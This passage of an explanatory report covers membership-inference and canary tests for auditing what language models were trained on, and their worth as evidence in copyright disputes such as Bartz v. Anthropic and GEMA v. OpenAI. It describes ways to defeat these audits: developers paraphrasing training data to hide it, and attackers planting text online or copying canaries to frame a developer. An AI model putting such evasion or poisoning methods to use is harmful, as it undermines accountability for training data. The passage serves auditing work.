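The test could expose undeclared training from before the developer's own run. If the developer in the hospital case said it had started from random weights, the maker of an open language model could use the test to show that the diagnostic model was derived from that language model. The test could not identify an undeclared dataset that the developer added later.

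### When someone tries to mislead the test

A developer that expects such tests can rewrite the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) used AI to paraphrase documents while keeping their meaning, then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the paraphrases. Nine membership tests became much less accurate, although some still detected a signal in certain settings. Paraphrasing would probably also remove a canary, and would make the original wording harder to extract.

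Someone could also frame an honest developer. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) considers an attacker who plants text on the internet, knowing that a developer will collect it. The text can make a membership test report that the developer used a book it had excluded. A random canary protects against accidental matches, but a dishonest publisher could copy its canary onto other websites and accuse a developer that had never used the publisher's pages. The publisher should therefore have to explain where else the canary appears.

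### What the results are worth in a dispute

A developer that denies using a publisher's website would find it hard to explain why its model ranks the published canary first out of 1,000. A court could check the publisher's commitment and repeat the ranking without seeing any training data. The developer might still have had permission, for example through a licence from another company that distributes the same articles, but it could no longer truthfully deny using the text.

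The evidence can disappear when a company retires a model. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application less than three months after they told the company about their results. Anyone relying on a test should have an independent witness run it and keep the full output, and should ask the court to order the developer to preserve the model.

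American courts have so far relied more on other evidence than on tests of the model. Ertan and colleagues point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* rested on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta* both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In a case brought by the music rights organisation GEMA against OpenAI, a German court found that memorised works inside a model could themselves be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Even a test result too weak to decide a case might help persuade a judge to order an inspection of the training data.

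A negative result is much less useful. In the OLMo experiment, the basic test missed 96.2% of the documents the model had seen once. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of image generators, warns that a negative result does not prove that a developer excluded an example, and that these audits cannot identify a model's complete training data. Canaries and watermarks do not help with data collected before anyone added them, which includes most of what is already on the internet. An auditor cannot extract long passages from a diagnostic model that returns only the name of a disease. If the developer in the hospital case tested its own model and found no trace of the 12,000 patients, the hospitals would have little more reason to believe its claim.
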